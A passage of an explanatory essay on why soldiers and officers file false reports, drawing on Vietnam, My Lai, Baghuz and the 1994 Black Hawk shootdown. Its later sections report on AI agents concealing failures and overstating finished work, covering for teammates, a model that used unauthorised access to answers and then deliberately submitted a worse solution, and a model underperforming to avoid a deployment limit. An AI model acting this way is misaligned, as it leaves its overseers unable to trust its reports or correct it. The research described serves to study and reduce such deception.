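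In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. A gap that wide should have caused concern, even though guerrillas may carry off a dead comrade's rifle. The Army promoted Ewell and gave him a higher command.

Douglas Kinnard served two tours in Vietnam, retired as a brigadier general and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Jones (2026), in *Post-War Truth Telling*, reports that 64 per cent replied. Of those who replied, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the ratio of enemy to American dead a misleading measure of progress. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that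 many commanders sent false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command.

The survey measures what generals believed, and some may have found it easier to criticise other people's reports than their own. More than a third of the generals did not reply, so the share of the whole group who believed that counts were often inflated could be from 39 to 75 per cent.

Askonas doubts that the totals at headquarters were off by more than 15 or 20 per cent. The largest share of the counted deaths came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious than those of infantry patrols. Fairly accurate totals are compatible with what the generals said. If a patrol counts a dead civilian as a guerrilla, and nobody finds the body of a guerrilla who was killed, the two errors cancel out in the total. Superiors deciding whom to promote rely on each commander's own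 figure, which can be badly inflated even when the total is fairly accurate.

### Requirements that nobody could meet

Officers also file false reports when they have no prospect of a reward. A 2002 study at the U.S. Army War College found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish everything the Army required of them as they prepared for deployment.

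In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), two retired officers teaching at the War College, studied what units reported in that position. They held discussions with scores of captains, majors, Pentagon staff officers and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many began by insisting that they had never filed a false report, but after about 20 minutes they would mention "fudging" or "checking the box" and then give examples freely. One squad of nine had its smartest member take the same online course nine times. Officers routinely invented dates for counselling sessions that had never happened, taking care to avoid weekends.

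Some of the lies were more serious. One captain falsified a brain-injury assessment by misreporting how far someone had stood from a bomb, because he feared that a lieutenant would otherwise have to leave in the middle of a handover. Officers told Wong and Gerras that they could distinguish reports that mattered, such as a call to evacuate casualties, from pointless paperwork. But they disagreed about which reports mattered. Some thought it harmless to keep quiet about a weapon fired by accident, while others considered this a serious breach of discipline.

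Staff officers at the Pentagon who received the reports said they did not trust the compliance data, and one said he used to send inaccurate figures himself. If every unit reports 100 per cent compliance regardless of what it has done, headquarters learns nothing from the reports and can't tell which units need help.

Wong and Gerras did not say exactly how many people they spoke to and did not choose them at random, so nobody can calculate from their work what share of Army reports is false. Their account is still persuasive because both senders and recipients of reports described the same practice. A 1970 War College study had also found that inaccurate reporting was rampant and that officers at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, had noticed it.

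### The unit that assessed its own strike at Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, Islamic State fighters attacked an American-backed Syrian force near Baghuz, and a US special forces officer ordered an airstrike. The officer was relying on a drone with a standard-definition camera and did not know that a second drone, with a better camera, showed women and children. An F-15E dropped three bombs, which may have killed as many as 64 women and children. *The military keeps finding it did nothing wrong when it investigates itself* (Schogol, 2021) summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case public.

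Immediately after the strike, only the ground unit that had ordered it assessed it. The unit judged the strike lawful and the number of civilian deaths small. An Air Force lawyer and an evaluator in the Pentagon inspector general's office tried to have the strike investigated as a possible war crime, but could not overcome opposition from their superiors. Central Command later said that at least four civilians had died, and very probably more. It could not say whether another 60 casualties were combatants.

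Soon after the newspaper's article appeared, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review (Human Rights Watch, 2022). He assigned it to General Michael Garrett, who headed a different command. Garrett's team of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. According to U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), the officer had acted reasonably on the information he had and had not broken the law of war. The team found that the military had missed its own deadlines and had never taken the steps that would have put the case in its reports to Congress, but found no intent to conceal anything. Garrett also denied any inherent conflict in how the military investigates civilian casualties.

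His evidence does not support that last conclusion. A conflict of interest comes from the arrangement, even when everyone involved is honest. The unit had an obvious reason to find its own strike lawful, and it wrote the first account. The summary of Garrett's method lists documents, reports, video and enquiries to military units but no interviews with survivors, so his team was poorly placed to discover anything the military had not recorded. Austin's criticism was milder. In a memo that The Independent quoted, he said that a timely review and a clear explanation could have prevented the perception that the department was not taking the strike seriously.

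Units do sometimes report their own mistakes. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) describes a study of more than 220 administrative investigations released by Central Command. Internal reports prompted 60.5 per cent of those from the period up to 2014. In one case from 2008, a company commander in Afghanistan mistook a man digging an irrigation ditch for someone planting a bomb. The commander authorised warning shots and, two minutes later, the shot that killed the man. The squad examined the site and reported what it found. The next day the task force commander appointed an investigator, who interviewed people from the victim's community. A commander who reviewed the findings called the death unnecessary. At Baghuz, nobody outside the unit made such an inquiry straight after the strike.

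Mahanty and his colleagues also found cases in which the investigating officer suspected that a unit had falsified its first report to hide harm to civilians. Investigators had interviewed civilians in only one case in five. Their study could not include cases that nobody had reported. In a survey of US personnel in Iraq, 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian. The proportion who would do it may well be lower, since saying so on a questionnaire has no consequences.

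### The first reports on My Lai

On 16 March 1968, an American infantry company met no resistance in the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai (4) and killed at least 175 to 200 villagers. It reported 90 enemy dead, and a second company nearby reported 38. After the story became public in 1969, Lieutenant General William Peers led the Army's inquiry into the killings and the cover-up. His team concluded that only three or four of the first company's victims were confirmed Viet Cong, according to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*.

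The inquiry could trace how one figure changed on its way up. At 8.40 that morning, the task force running the operation logged 69 enemy dead inside the hamlet. The report took almost an hour to reach brigade headquarters, and by then someone had attributed the deaths to artillery and changed their location to 600 metres outside the hamlet. In the chapter of the Peers report that Famous Trials reproduces, the investigators infer that this was done to avoid questions from division headquarters, where someone might have asked how small arms could have killed 83 enemy in one place with no American casualties and few captured weapons. The division later selected the operation for a special report because it had apparently gone so well. The task force commander, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, responded by describing a battle that never took place.

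Accurate information also reached senior officers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had landed several times to help villagers, reported the killings before noon to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke. Other crew members confirmed his account, and some put the dead at over 100. But Watke took the complaint to Barker, whose own troops were accused. That afternoon Colonel Oran Henderson, the brigade commander, ordered a company back to count the bodies, but the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, cancelled the order.

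Koster then had Henderson investigate, although Henderson had flown over the hamlet during the attack and the accused men belonged to his brigade. Henderson spoke to Thompson and other airmen. By his own account, he then assembled 30 to 40 soldiers from the infantry company, complimented them on the operation and asked them as a group whether anyone had seen atrocities. He told his superiors that 20 civilians had died by accident. His written report in April filled two typed pages and did not mention Thompson.

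The infantry company's captain and Watke both told their men not to discuss the matter during the investigation. Such an instruction can keep witnesses from influencing one another, but no real investigation followed, and it mainly kept the story from spreading. Watke believed that Barker was lying and that a cover-up was taking place, but he was reluctant to take the accusation outside the division.

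By the time Peers's team arrived, almost all the relevant files were gone. Barker was dead, and six officers who had held key positions refused to testify. Many other witnesses were eager to talk, and the team concluded that any serious questioning right after the killings would have revealed everything. This may be too optimistic, because in March 1968 the witnesses were still serving beside the killers, and by the time Peers questioned them the story was public.

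### When honesty pays

How a report is used affects the incentive to tell the truth. Let L be the loss someone suffers by admitting a failure. If he hides the failure, he loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case he loses L plus an extra penalty F for hiding it. With a probability p of discovery, his expected loss from hiding it is p(L + F). Honesty is in his interest when L is no greater than that, which means that p must be at least L/(L + F).

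If L and F are both 10, honesty is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is at least 0.5. If L falls to 1 and F to 9, the chance need only be 0.1. Honesty becomes much easier to sustain, even though the total penalty for someone caught hiding a failure drops from 20 to 10. If L stayed at 10, F would have to rise to 90 to lower the required chance to 0.1.

When units are judged by body counts, a false report can earn a reward as well as avoid a penalty. Suppose a truthful report brings a penalty L, a detected false report brings L plus a further penalty F, and an undetected false report brings a gain G. The reporter then does at least as well by telling the truth when the probability of detection, p, is at least (L + G)/(L + F + G).

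| Cost of admitting (L) | Extra penalty for hiding (F) | Gain from an undetected lie (G) | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |

The last row resembles My Lai, where an honest report could have led to a murder charge and the penalty for lying added little to that. In the cases that Wong and Gerras describe, officers lied about training even though L was modest, mostly the embarrassment of being the one commander who reported 85 per cent. But p was close to zero because the staff did not check, and F was small because everyone did the same.

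The condition leaves out a lot. Thompson complained with no evident benefit to himself. An Army photographer and an Army journalist also saw the killings at My Lai but reported nothing, even though they were outside Barker's command and so had less reason than the infantrymen to fear retaliation. The journalist wrote an article praising the operation, and the photographer kept his colour pictures and later sold them. People also have to guess at p. The condition is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting what a particular witness will do.

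### Testing the remedies

Protected testimony, such as a pilot's confidential statement to Army safety investigators, lowers L because the pilot risks less by admitting an error than he would under threat of charges. The protection works only to the extent that the witness trusts it. Mahanty's interviewees said that the word "investigation" alone made many service members wary, because they associated it with punishment.

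Kinnard had to defend his promise of anonymity. William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, telephoned him several times after the book came out to ask which general had made a certain comment, and Kinnard would not tell him. Westmoreland later sued the broadcaster CBS for libel, and in 1983 a court issued a subpoena for the questionnaires on the network's behalf, which Kinnard hired lawyers to fight. The generals' candour is some evidence that promising anonymity encourages truthful reports, but Kinnard did not put the same questions to a group without that promise.

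Protecting confidential admissions can let wrongdoers escape punishment. A pilot who admits in confidence that he was showing off when he crashed may go on flying. In most accidents, a separate disciplinary inquiry can still prove the same facts from the wreckage, the radar data and its own interviews, but it will fail when the confidential admission is the only evidence. The military gives up that punishment to learn about a danger that could kill the next crew. Giving it up would not be worthwhile after a massacre, because there is much less to learn and much more to punish.

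Independent investigators raise p because admitting the failure wouldn't harm them, so they have less reason to stop looking. It could have harmed Henderson, which made him a bad choice even before he did anything wrong. But independence is a matter of degree. Garrett was outside the command that carried out the Baghuz strike but belonged to the same military, and his team worked largely from its records. Outsiders also tend to arrive late. The Defense Legal Policy Board recommended that senior operational commanders learn of civilian casualties immediately, or as soon as circumstances permit. They could then send someone from outside the unit before its members settle on a common account.

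Cross-checking sources also raises p, and it often takes little effort. Anyone at Koster's headquarters could have compared the number of enemy dead with the number of captured weapons, or the infantry's figures with the helicopter crews' estimates. In April a Vietnamese district chief alleged that American troops had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another. Koster responded by asking Henderson to put his earlier findings in writing.

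For routine reports, Wong and Gerras suggest sampling and audits instead of relying on an officer's signature. An auditor who checks one report in ten, and always recognises a false one, sets p at 0.1. That is enough when L is 1 and F is 9, but far too little when both are 10. An audit works best when admitting a shortfall does the officer little harm. Wong and Gerras want leaders to accept a report of 85 per cent in some areas, which is close to the 86 per cent that a company commander could have managed in 2002. They also want the Army to cut its requirements.

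Penalties for concealment raise F, but they do little if nobody expects to be caught. They can also discourage people who have already lied from telling the truth. By April, Henderson could not have told the truth about My Lai without admitting that his reports in March were false. A lighter penalty for people who correct a false report before anyone discovers it would make it easier for them to come forward. Penalties for false accusers, like those the Army introduced in 2025, can deter people from making honest complaints they cannot prove.

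### AI agents that misreport their work

AI agents also hide failures from the people they work for. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a test of 11 widely used agents on simple tasks that involved reading, writing or searching for files. The researchers introduced ordinary obstacles, such as a broken tool or a file that the agent could not open. Without being told to, all 11 agents sometimes concealed the obstacle instead of reporting it. The researchers likened this to subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

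More recent evidence suggests that pressure makes the problem worse. In *DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests published in October, agents deceived more often under pressure than in neutral conditions on all three kinds of task. In one case, the agent had not modified the code it was supposed to fix, and it was warned in its instructions that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty in its evaluation. It understood the defect but relied on limited test results to overstate what it had finished. In another, the agent's tools had failed, so it could not complete an independent check required by the security procedure, but it was urged in its instructions to report success.

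The officers Wong and Gerras studied would recognise both situations. *DecepEval* also notes that an agent can deceive without inventing any facts, much as the officers did when they "met the intent". But urging an agent to report success comes close to ordering a false report, so some of this behaviour may be obedience.

An agent in a team may also have a reason to cover for another. If training rewards every member when the team appears to succeed, an agent that checks the others' work reduces its own reward by exposing a mistake. It is then in much the same position as a soldier deciding whether to report someone in his unit, although it has no friendships to protect.

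### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried something like protected testimony for models. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method in which the model writes a second output, called a "confession", after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test and admits it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward.

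This sets L to zero, so the honesty condition holds for any chance of discovery. The judge still has to score true confessions higher than false ones, which Barak and colleagues think is achievable even with a judge that models can fool. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests. Cheating is then more likely to earn the reward. Afterwards, a false confession might still fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily verify it, so a true confession is more likely to be rewarded as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

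OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. If so, the model left 8.8 per cent of its violations unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of its answers, or 22 per cent if it misbehaved in a fifth.

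In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the main answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by adding a false word count after each one. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions improved until the model was admitting nearly all of its failures. This is the strongest result for the method because it suggests that confessions can stay honest even while the main answers get worse.

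Most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Protection doesn't help there, just as it would not have corrected the Vincennes crew's memories. The follow-up by Barak and colleagues found a different weakness. In one test, the model learned that scoring above 50 per cent would stop its deployment, and its confessions appeared to get worse after training. In most of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. The researchers also warn that a model may answer their questions honestly without disclosing things they did not think to ask about.

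OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. A researcher writing as abhishuoza reproduced the main results in a limited form with a much smaller model. The smaller model stayed honest when instructions pushed against honesty, but not when given an explicit jailbreak, a prompt written to override a model's training. Its honesty also depended heavily on how well it could check its own work.

A company could ask each member of the database team for a confession as soon as the run ends. This might reveal more than an interview the next day, because the model would still have access to the internal computations behind its answer. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested how much this access helps.

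### Models that work for the grader

Confession training assumes that a model that learns to be honest for a reward will stay honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper studies versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. It examines whether these models did what their developers intended or what they thought would earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. If the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

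To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

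| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts. The researchers suspect that documents about promises and honesty made both copies somewhat more honest in general, which makes the gap more informative than either rate alone. To check the method, they trained other models to please a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority. The result covers coding tasks and versions without safety training, so it does not show how the released o3 behaves.

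A model of this kind would probably confess readily as long as it believed that the grader of confessions rewarded honesty. It might stop if it believed that nobody was scoring its confessions or that developers were using them against it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos that recalls the relocated body count at My Lai. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

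### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Companies that test their own models are in a similar position to the unit at Baghuz. In late 2026, two of them gave outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

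An Army investigating officer can have commanders order soldiers to appear, but the commander who appointed him may reject or change his findings. The evaluators have more control over what they publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports, and OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. But the evaluators cannot summon witnesses, and their access depends on the company's agreement, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be gentle. The companies' employees have careers to protect, so the honesty condition applies to them much as it does to officers.

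The condition applies differently to AI agents. An agent has no promotion to lose, and once training ends, a promise of immunity or a threat of punishment is only more text. That text may still influence what the agent does, as the *DecepEval* cases show, but the agent's basic incentives come from training. The developer therefore has to satisfy the condition through how it scores the model during training.

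Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of success, −1 if it catches the report as false, and 0 for an honest report of failure. If the grader catches a false report with probability p, such a report earns 1 − 2p on average, so training favours it unless the grader catches at least half. If an honest report of failure earned 0.8, catching a tenth would be enough, but the agent might learn to give up early because admitting failure would earn almost as much as succeeding. OpenAI avoids this by scoring the confession separately from the task, but the model then keeps the reward for any cheating it admits. The developer can still penalise cheating that it discovers by other means, much as a disciplinary inquiry can run alongside a safety investigation. Penalising models for what they confess, however, would give them a reason to hide it.

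Cross-checking is far easier with agents than with soldiers. In the database case, a program could have compared the first worker's report of warnings with the planner's message that the copy had finished, and it could check every message this way with little computation. For anything the trace records, p can be close to 1. Confessions are more useful for what the trace doesn't show, such as whether the planner recognised the warning as important before leaving it out.

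## Tracing a failure to agents and to the links between them

An honest and fairly complete account of a failure still leaves open which acts caused it. In a coordinated unit, one member's mistake often does harm only because another member fails to catch it. Sometimes the failure comes from a message between two people who each had some reason to think they were doing their job.

### How two F-15s came to shoot down two Black Hawks

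On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, but the F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and its allies protected Iraqi Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel.

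The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later reviewed the case. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), describes who was supposed to keep the aircraft apart. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft, circled over Turkey and tracked aircraft in the area. Its enroute controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone, and a second controller handled those inside it. A senior director supervised both, under a mission crew commander. The AWACS also carried the Airborne Command Element, an officer who acted for the operation's director of operations and could order fighters to break off an attack. The F-15s had to search the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. The Black Hawks carried people and supplies for an Army centre inside Iraq, which planned their flights separately from the Air Force.

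On the day, the helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, explain that the helicopters were exempt from waiting for the search because they flew so often to the town of Zakhu, just inside the zone. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exemption. The day's flying schedule listed the helicopters "as required", without times.

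The F-15 pilots and the helicopter crews could not hear each other. The F-15 pilots had switched to the radio frequency for the no-fly zone, while the helicopter crews had stayed on the one for aircraft travelling to and from it. Mode I, a general identification signal, used code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside, and the helicopters were still sending 42. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong. The lead F-15 pilot got no Mode I reply. He also tried Mode IV, an encrypted signal that identifies friendly aircraft with high confidence, and received a friendly reply for about a second. Later attempts got no reply, and nobody has established why.

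The radar crew knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu and were flying east. The pilots had given their destination by its code name, but the enroute controller did not know that this meant Irbil, a city deep in the zone, and did not look it up. He never handed the helicopters over to the second controller. Then mountains blocked their signals, and the letter H that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the screens. The surveillance officer had put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the drifting symbol, but the senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. It was the crew's first day together, so two experienced instructors had come along to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

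The lead pilot reported a low, slow contact, and a controller told him there was nothing on radar at that position. When he reported it again, the enroute controller said he could see radar returns there, but did not say they might be friendly. In the last seven minutes before the shootdown, the radar aircraft received the helicopters' identification signals, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. In the final two minutes, the symbols for the fighters and the helicopters were too close together on the screens to tell apart.

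The F-15 pilots each flew past once to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds, and his wingman for two or three from further away. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on short wings, which resembled the weapons on a Hind, and none of the pilots' training pictures showed a Black Hawk with these tanks. The lead pilot decided he had seen Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", and the lead pilot took this as confirmation. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He also commanded the squadron, which may have made the lead pilot, a captain, less inclined to question a vague reply. The lead pilot told the radar aircraft that they were engaging and fired at the rear helicopter. The wingman fired at the other on the lead pilot's instruction.

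### What the accident board left out

The commander of the operation first ordered a safety investigation, in which testimony is confidential. The defense secretary replaced it the same day with an accident investigation because that allowed more public disclosure. A board under an Air Force major general then took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks.

The board's president attributed the shootdown to a chain of events. The operation's headquarters had not given its components clear guidance, so they misunderstood their responsibilities and never properly combined Army helicopter flights with Air Force operations. The radar crew then made mistakes, the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and the wingman, who had been unable to identify them, did not tell him so.

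GAO found that the board had met its objectives but that its report had three defects. First, the report did not mention that the F-15 pilots had read but not followed a standing order to tell the Airborne Command Element whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. The board left this out because the officer in that role had overheard the intercept anyway. The board did not know that a week earlier F-15 pilots had ignored an Airborne Command Element's calls to break off an intercept, or that the director of operations had responded by telling the F-15 representative that the order must be followed.

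The board also repeated a former commander's testimony that the Airborne Command Element had no authority to make decisions, although better-informed witnesses had told it otherwise and the events of the previous week supported them. The board's president wrote that the helicopters' wrong Mode I code had prevented the F-15s from receiving a Mode I reply. But an Air Force analysis found that the lead pilot's equipment, at the settings he described for some of his attempts, should have shown a reply whatever code the helicopters were using.

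All three defects made the fighter pilots or the Airborne Command Element look less responsible than the evidence indicated. GAO found no sign that anyone had improperly influenced the board. It thought a fuller report would have reached the same conclusion about the cause, but that the missing information could have affected the discipline that followed.

Officials told GAO about other things the board had not examined. F-15 and F-16 pilots were rivals, and F-16s had made the only previous kill in the operation. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and the overall commander thought this was partly why the pilots hurried. The mission director on the ground said the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. The Airborne Command Element testified that he had not stepped in because he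 did not expect the pilots to attack so quickly.

### The outcome for 14 officers

The Air Force split the disciplinary cases between two commands.

| Officers | Charges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior director on the radar aircraft | Dereliction of duty | Acquitted by court-martial |
| Mission crew commander, two controllers and Airborne Command Element | Dereliction of duty | Letters of reprimand, one of them as formal non-judicial punishment |
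| Commander of the radar crew's squadron | None | Retired without taking up a promotion for which he had been selected |
| Mission director on the ground | None | Found blameless |
| Wingman | Dereliction of duty and negligent homicide | Charges dropped after a hearing; letter of reprimand |
| Lead pilot | None | Letter of reprimand |
| Five senior officers of the operation | Dereliction of duty against two, later dismissed | Two letters of admonition, one letter of counselling, no action against two |

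In August 1995, after a congressional hearing on the case, the Air Force chief of staff found that some of these officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failure to meet Air Force standards. He wrote new letters for seven of them. He also disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years and three members of the radar crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

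The reasons for these decisions show how responsibility can shift from one person to the next. The officer who investigated the radar crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide because the pilots' mistake was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". This is hard to accept, since the crew was there partly to tell fighters which aircraft were friendly. The officer who heard the wingman's case thought that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered. If so, the lead pilot had already relieved him of the duty to identify the helicopters. The accident board, however, had concluded that the lead pilot reasonably relied on the wingman's reply, "tally two". These findings conflict because, if the lead pilot announced the attack before he heard the reply, he did not rely on it.

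The two commands also investigated differently. Investigators of the radar crew took new testimony, flew on an AWACS and observed simulated missions. The commander of the pilots' own wing led the inquiry into them, took no new testimony and relied on the board's report, which had omissions. This may help explain why the only person court-martialed had been on the radar aircraft. GAO could not settle the matter because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who made the decisions.

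Leveson and colleagues add that the threat of charges probably shaped the pilots' statements, and that their first explanations differed significantly from those they gave a week later. According to GAO, for example, the lead pilot said on the day of the shootdown that his first Mode IV check had been positive, but nine days later he told the board that the friendly reply had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly in the equipment. He had forgotten to switch on his cockpit tape, so investigators depended heavily on his and the wingman's accounts. The threat of charges obscured the radar crew's roles as well. The surveillance staff said they were responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers said that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere.

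### Three explanations and the corrections they suggest

The board's chain of events suggested a repair for each link, and commanders began making repairs the next day. They put helicopter flight times in the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV was working before it entered the zone. The Air Force later retrained its radar crews and improved pilots' training in recognising aircraft. These changes were sensible and most were quick, but one Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in the shootdown. A list of broken links does not explain why there were so many in an operation that had flown for three years without a major accident.

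In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, offers an explanation he calls "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from the written procedure. For example, controllers were supposed to hand aircraft over at the edge of the zone, but the Black Hawks usually stayed near the boundary for a short time. Handing them over twice was a nuisance, so the enroute controller kept them. This worked until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone. Snook concludes that everyone behaved much as theory would predict.

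If drift was the cause, punishing one controller would achieve little, because the next crew would inherit the same routine. Commanders would do better to compare practice with procedure regularly and then either enforce the procedure or rewrite it. Drift is a less convincing explanation for the F-15 pilots' actions, because their commanders had already noticed that pilots were disregarding the Airborne Command Element, and a verbal reminder of the rule a week before had not corrected the problem.

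Leveson and colleagues start from the hazard that someone might fire at a friendly aircraft. At each level, from the pilots to the senior American commander in Europe, they ask what should have prevented this and why it failed. They look at what orders people gave, what those people believed about the situation, what feedback they received and how they coordinated with others controlling the same aircraft.

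This method reveals a failure that is easy to miss in a chain of events. The commander of the whole operation also flew with the F-16 squadron, and he saw the Black Hawks' flight times at its briefings. He assumed that every squadron received them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the times because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their squadron leader had not asked. The commander had checked, in a sense, but what he saw in one squadron misled him about the other. To correct this, headquarters needs a formal way to find out what each squadron actually receives.

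Explaining the accident as a simple chain of events leads to the wrong remedy for the radio failure. In that account, the helicopter crews were on the wrong frequency and should be told to switch. Leveson and colleagues point out that switching would not have helped, because the F-15s used jam-resistant radios that the helicopters lacked, and the fighter pilots' orders did not include Black Hawks among the aircraft for which they should use the ordinary mode. Staff had even told the commander that the helicopters' use of the other frequency was a safety measure. Reprimanding the crews for it would have been unfair and would have left the two pairs of aircraft unable to talk.

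The same comparison helps with the missed handover. Snook blames a broken computer terminal that had interfered with communication between the two controllers, but fixing it would probably not have changed much. Leveson and colleagues note that enroute controllers normally kept the helicopters even when they sat beside their fellow controllers.

Leveson's analysis seems the most useful of the three for deciding what to repair. It was never meant to determine blame, and it does not clear everybody. The lead pilot had time for a second look at two slow helicopters that were not threatening him. The wingman later told GAO, "We should have taken another pass".

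### Naming the decisive error in an AI team

Researchers who study teams of AI agents have tried to automate this kind of inquiry. They call it failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent and the step that led to a team's failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines it formally. An agent's action at a given step of a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run change accordingly, would make the run succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

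In the database case, this would probably be the planner's message that left out the warning. The engineer who turned off the backups could not be named, because he does not appear in the trace.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 agent teams. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each failure, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases. They chose the labels by reading and discussion, without rerunning the teams, so a high score on the benchmark shows agreement with the experts but does not prove that the named step caused the failure.

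The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model as the investigator. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on that half until one step is left. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when it was not given the correct answer to the team's task.

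| Method | Automatically built teams: agent | Automatically built teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Halving | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

Reading the whole log was clearly best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour, but it was poor at finding the step. For the automatically built teams, whose logs had at most ten steps, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing. Two of them beat guessing when the model was given the correct answer.

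Small errors of judgment compound in the other two methods. If a model reading the log one step at a time wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound steps, it has only a 14 per cent chance of reaching an error at step 40 without a false alarm. Repeatedly halving a log of 128 steps until one step is left takes seven decisions, and a model that makes each decision correctly 90 per cent of the time finds the right step in fewer than half of cases. In the experiment, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell almost to zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

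These methods are more useful for analyzing many failures together than for explaining one. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the results for the hand-built team, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A company deciding which agent to improve could therefore learn something from attributions that are often wrong individually, but it should not rely on a single attribution to explain last night's lost records.

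### Results from 2026

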